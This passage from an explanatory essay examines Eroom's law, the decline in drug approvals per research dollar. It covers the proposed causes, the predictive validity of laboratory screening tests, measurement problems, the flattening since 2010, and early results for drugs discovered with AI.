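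New drugs have to compete with old ones that still work and have become cheap. Generic copies of older drugs filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and fill more than 90 percent today, often at a tenth of the original price. Existing antibiotics make a new one less valuable, though no harder to discover. Companies therefore move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed. This cause fits the steady decline well, because every successful drug adds to the competition.

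Regulators have also demanded more evidence, especially after a 1962 law prompted by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Regulation can explain sixty years of decline only if the rules kept tightening, because one law could explain only a single drop. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society expects. Few people would want to return to the way researchers treated patients in 1950.

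The third proposed cause is loose spending. Returns on drug research were very good from at least the 1960s until about 2000, so companies could respond to problems by adding money and staff. Loose spending is hard to distinguish from more sensible spending, though. If each successful drug earns more, it is worth spending more to find one, and the cost per drug will rise even if drugs are no harder to discover.

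Finally, companies may have relied too much on testing huge numbers of compounds against single molecules in the body. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year, and that the cost of screening them fell tenfold. Yet it reports that drugs are more likely to fail in human trials today than in the 1970s. Lubroth, summarizing the original argument, describes success rates as flat for fifty years.

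Another common explanation is that researchers made the easy discoveries first. Scannell and Bosley object that this can be circular, because falling productivity is often the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder.

### How well laboratory tests predict results in patients

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the tests used to choose drugs have become worse at predicting what happens in people. They measure a test's predictive validity by the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results in patients. In their model, a company develops only the candidates that score above a threshold. Under many conditions, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the company's choices more than testing ten times as many candidates, and it could sometimes offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested.

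Suppose a company picks the top scorer from a large group of drug candidates, and that scores and true quality both follow a bell curve. If both are measured in standard deviations above average, the expected quality of its choice is the expected top score multiplied by the correlation between scores and quality. The expected top score rises slowly, from 3.2 among 1,000 candidates to 3.9 among 10,000 and 4.4 among 100,000.

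| Correlation with results in patients | Candidates tested | Expected quality of the top scorer, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

Adding more tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test is set to accept the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70, and more of the drugs they select are bad.

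Scannell and Bosley (2016) think the best tests became redundant because they succeeded. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified effective drugs, which became cheap competition for new ones and pushed research toward other diseases. The choice of test can matter a great deal. The first sulfa drug was a dye that worked in mice but not in laboratory dishes, so a company that screened only in dishes would have rejected it, however many other dyes it tested.

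This history is still a hypothesis. Measuring predictive validity precisely would require giving patients many drug candidates, including bad ones. The model shows that a small decline in validity could cancel out large gains in speed, but it doesn't show that such a decline happened.

### What an approval measures

An approval counts the same whether a drug cures a fatal disease or barely helps. The 46 new drugs listed in the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) include the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening inherited disease. They also include a new injection of Keytruda, a cancer drug first approved in 2014. The COVID-19 vaccines are missing from such lists because a different part of the FDA approves vaccines.

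Health gained is a better measure of output but harder to attribute to research. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from cancer and heart disease, and divided them by the number of publications or clinical trials on each disease. The table compares how long each measure of productivity took to halve.

| Output | Research effort | Period | Years to halve |
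|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Spending, adjusted for inflation | 1950–2010 | 9 |
| New drugs | Spending, adjusted for researchers' pay | 1970–2015 | 20 |
| Years of life saved, cancer | Clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 12 |
| Years of life saved, cancer | All publications | 1975–2006 | 116 |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | Clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 10 |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | All publications | 1968–2011 | 19 |

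Bloom's drug series differs from Scannell's partly because it starts and ends in different years, and partly because of how spending is adjusted. Researchers' pay rose faster than prices, so part of the extra spending bought no extra research. All the measures show falling productivity, but how fast it falls for cancer depends almost entirely on how one counts research effort. The health figures also include gains from other causes, such as less smoking.

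Because development takes 10 to 15 years, dividing one year's approvals by the same year's spending matches approved drugs with spending on a later generation. This hardly affects the trend while spending grows steadily, but slower spending growth can by itself look like an improvement. For example, if approvals stay constant and spending growth slows from 8 percent a year to 2 percent, the ratio immediately declines more slowly, even though the drugs being approved came from the years of rapid growth.

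Estimates of the cost of developing a drug range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. Some of the difference comes from which companies researchers study. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* describes one estimate with a mean of $1.3 billion, based on public accounts of mostly small and mid-sized companies, and another with a mean of about $2.8 billion, based on confidential data from ten large companies. The large companies may have paid more for trials, and the second estimate also used a higher assumed failure rate.

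These estimates usually include the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, which makes up a third to a half of the total. At 10 percent a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $259 million. Eroom's law requires no assumed return because it is based on the number of approvals divided by the industry's actual spending, which includes the money spent on every failed drug. But this ratio combines all diseases, so a shift towards cancer research could lower it even if no disease had become harder to treat. In the estimate from public accounts, the median cost was $766 million for neurology drugs and $2.8 billion for drugs against cancer and immune diseases.

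### The change since 2010

The decline seems to have stopped around when the 2012 article's data ended. In 2020, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported a modest improvement, and Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, also describe 2010 as an apparent turning point. More recently, Scannell said in the interview with Lubroth that the ratio has stayed roughly flat. Yearly approvals have about doubled since 2010, so a flat ratio means inflation-adjusted spending has about doubled too.

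Better genetics is one explanation. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can build a more realistic laboratory model and identify the patients most likely to benefit. This fits Scannell and Bosley's argument. But many such diseases are rare, and the average number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. If approvals per dollar stay the same while each drug suits half as many patients, the number of patients helped per dollar falls by half.

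The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, close to the average of 47 for the previous ten years. Twenty of those drugs worked in a new way, and BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found that the year's approvals were about as innovative as those of 2024. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) shows that the agency had matched the 2025 total by 9 October. By 24 November it had approved 57, two short of the 2018 record, according to Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026).

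Success rates and profits show less sign of progress. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval, though that figure comes from older studies and may not reflect any recent improvement. Scannell told Lubroth that financial returns on research had probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, though they may have risen slightly, mainly because of the new weight-loss drugs.

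### Drugs found with AI

Early trials suggest that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at choosing ones that work. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group counted trials of drugs that companies had discovered with AI. In Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the average rate. With only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be from about 12 to 74 percent.

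In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company had used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over twelve weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so the larger trial will be a much better test. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Rentosertib will also compete with another drug that the FDA approved for the same disease in 2025.

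AI could raise approvals per dollar by reducing the cost of discovery and laboratory testing, which account for roughly 42 to 50 percent of research costs. Making them free would raise the ratio by a factor of 1.7 to 2, undoing seven to nine years of Eroom's law. Using AI to choose better candidates could achieve more. Failures account for about 75 percent of costs, so if every candidate succeeded at the same cost as today's successes, the ratio would rise fourfold, undoing 18 years of decline. Reversing much more of the decline would also require cheaper or shorter trials.

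Scannell expects AI to help most when companies combine it with tests that predict human results well. Using data from poor biological models, he told Lubroth, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He notes that earlier tools such as DNA sequencing improved enormously without raising overall productivity. But AI trained on good human data could improve prediction, and under his own model even a small improvement would be valuable.

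### What would count as a break in the trend

As with HIV deaths, AI Impacts' formula can't score a recovery in drug productivity, but it is still possible to test whether the decline has ended. At the old rate, approvals per dollar would have fallen by another factor of 3.4 between 2010 and 2026, and a new drug would now cost about $7.4 billion. Approvals typically vary by only about ten a year around their recent average of 47, far too little to explain a 3.4-fold difference, so if approvals per dollar have really stayed flat, the decline has ended.

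A recovery would require a sustained rise in approvals per dollar. Doubling the ratio would undo nine years of the earlier decline and, at constant spending, would require about 94 approvals a year. If spending hasn't grown, the 57 approvals by late November 2026 would undo about two and a half years of that decline, but a single year that good could easily be chance. Five-year averages are more reliable, and they barely changed, rising from 45.6 approvals a year in 2016–2020 to 47.4 in 2021–2025.

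A doubling of the five-year ratio would be convincing if the new drugs also helped as many patients as earlier ones did, and by as much. At the usual pace, most drugs that researchers start work on in 2026 would not reach the market until 2036 to 2041.
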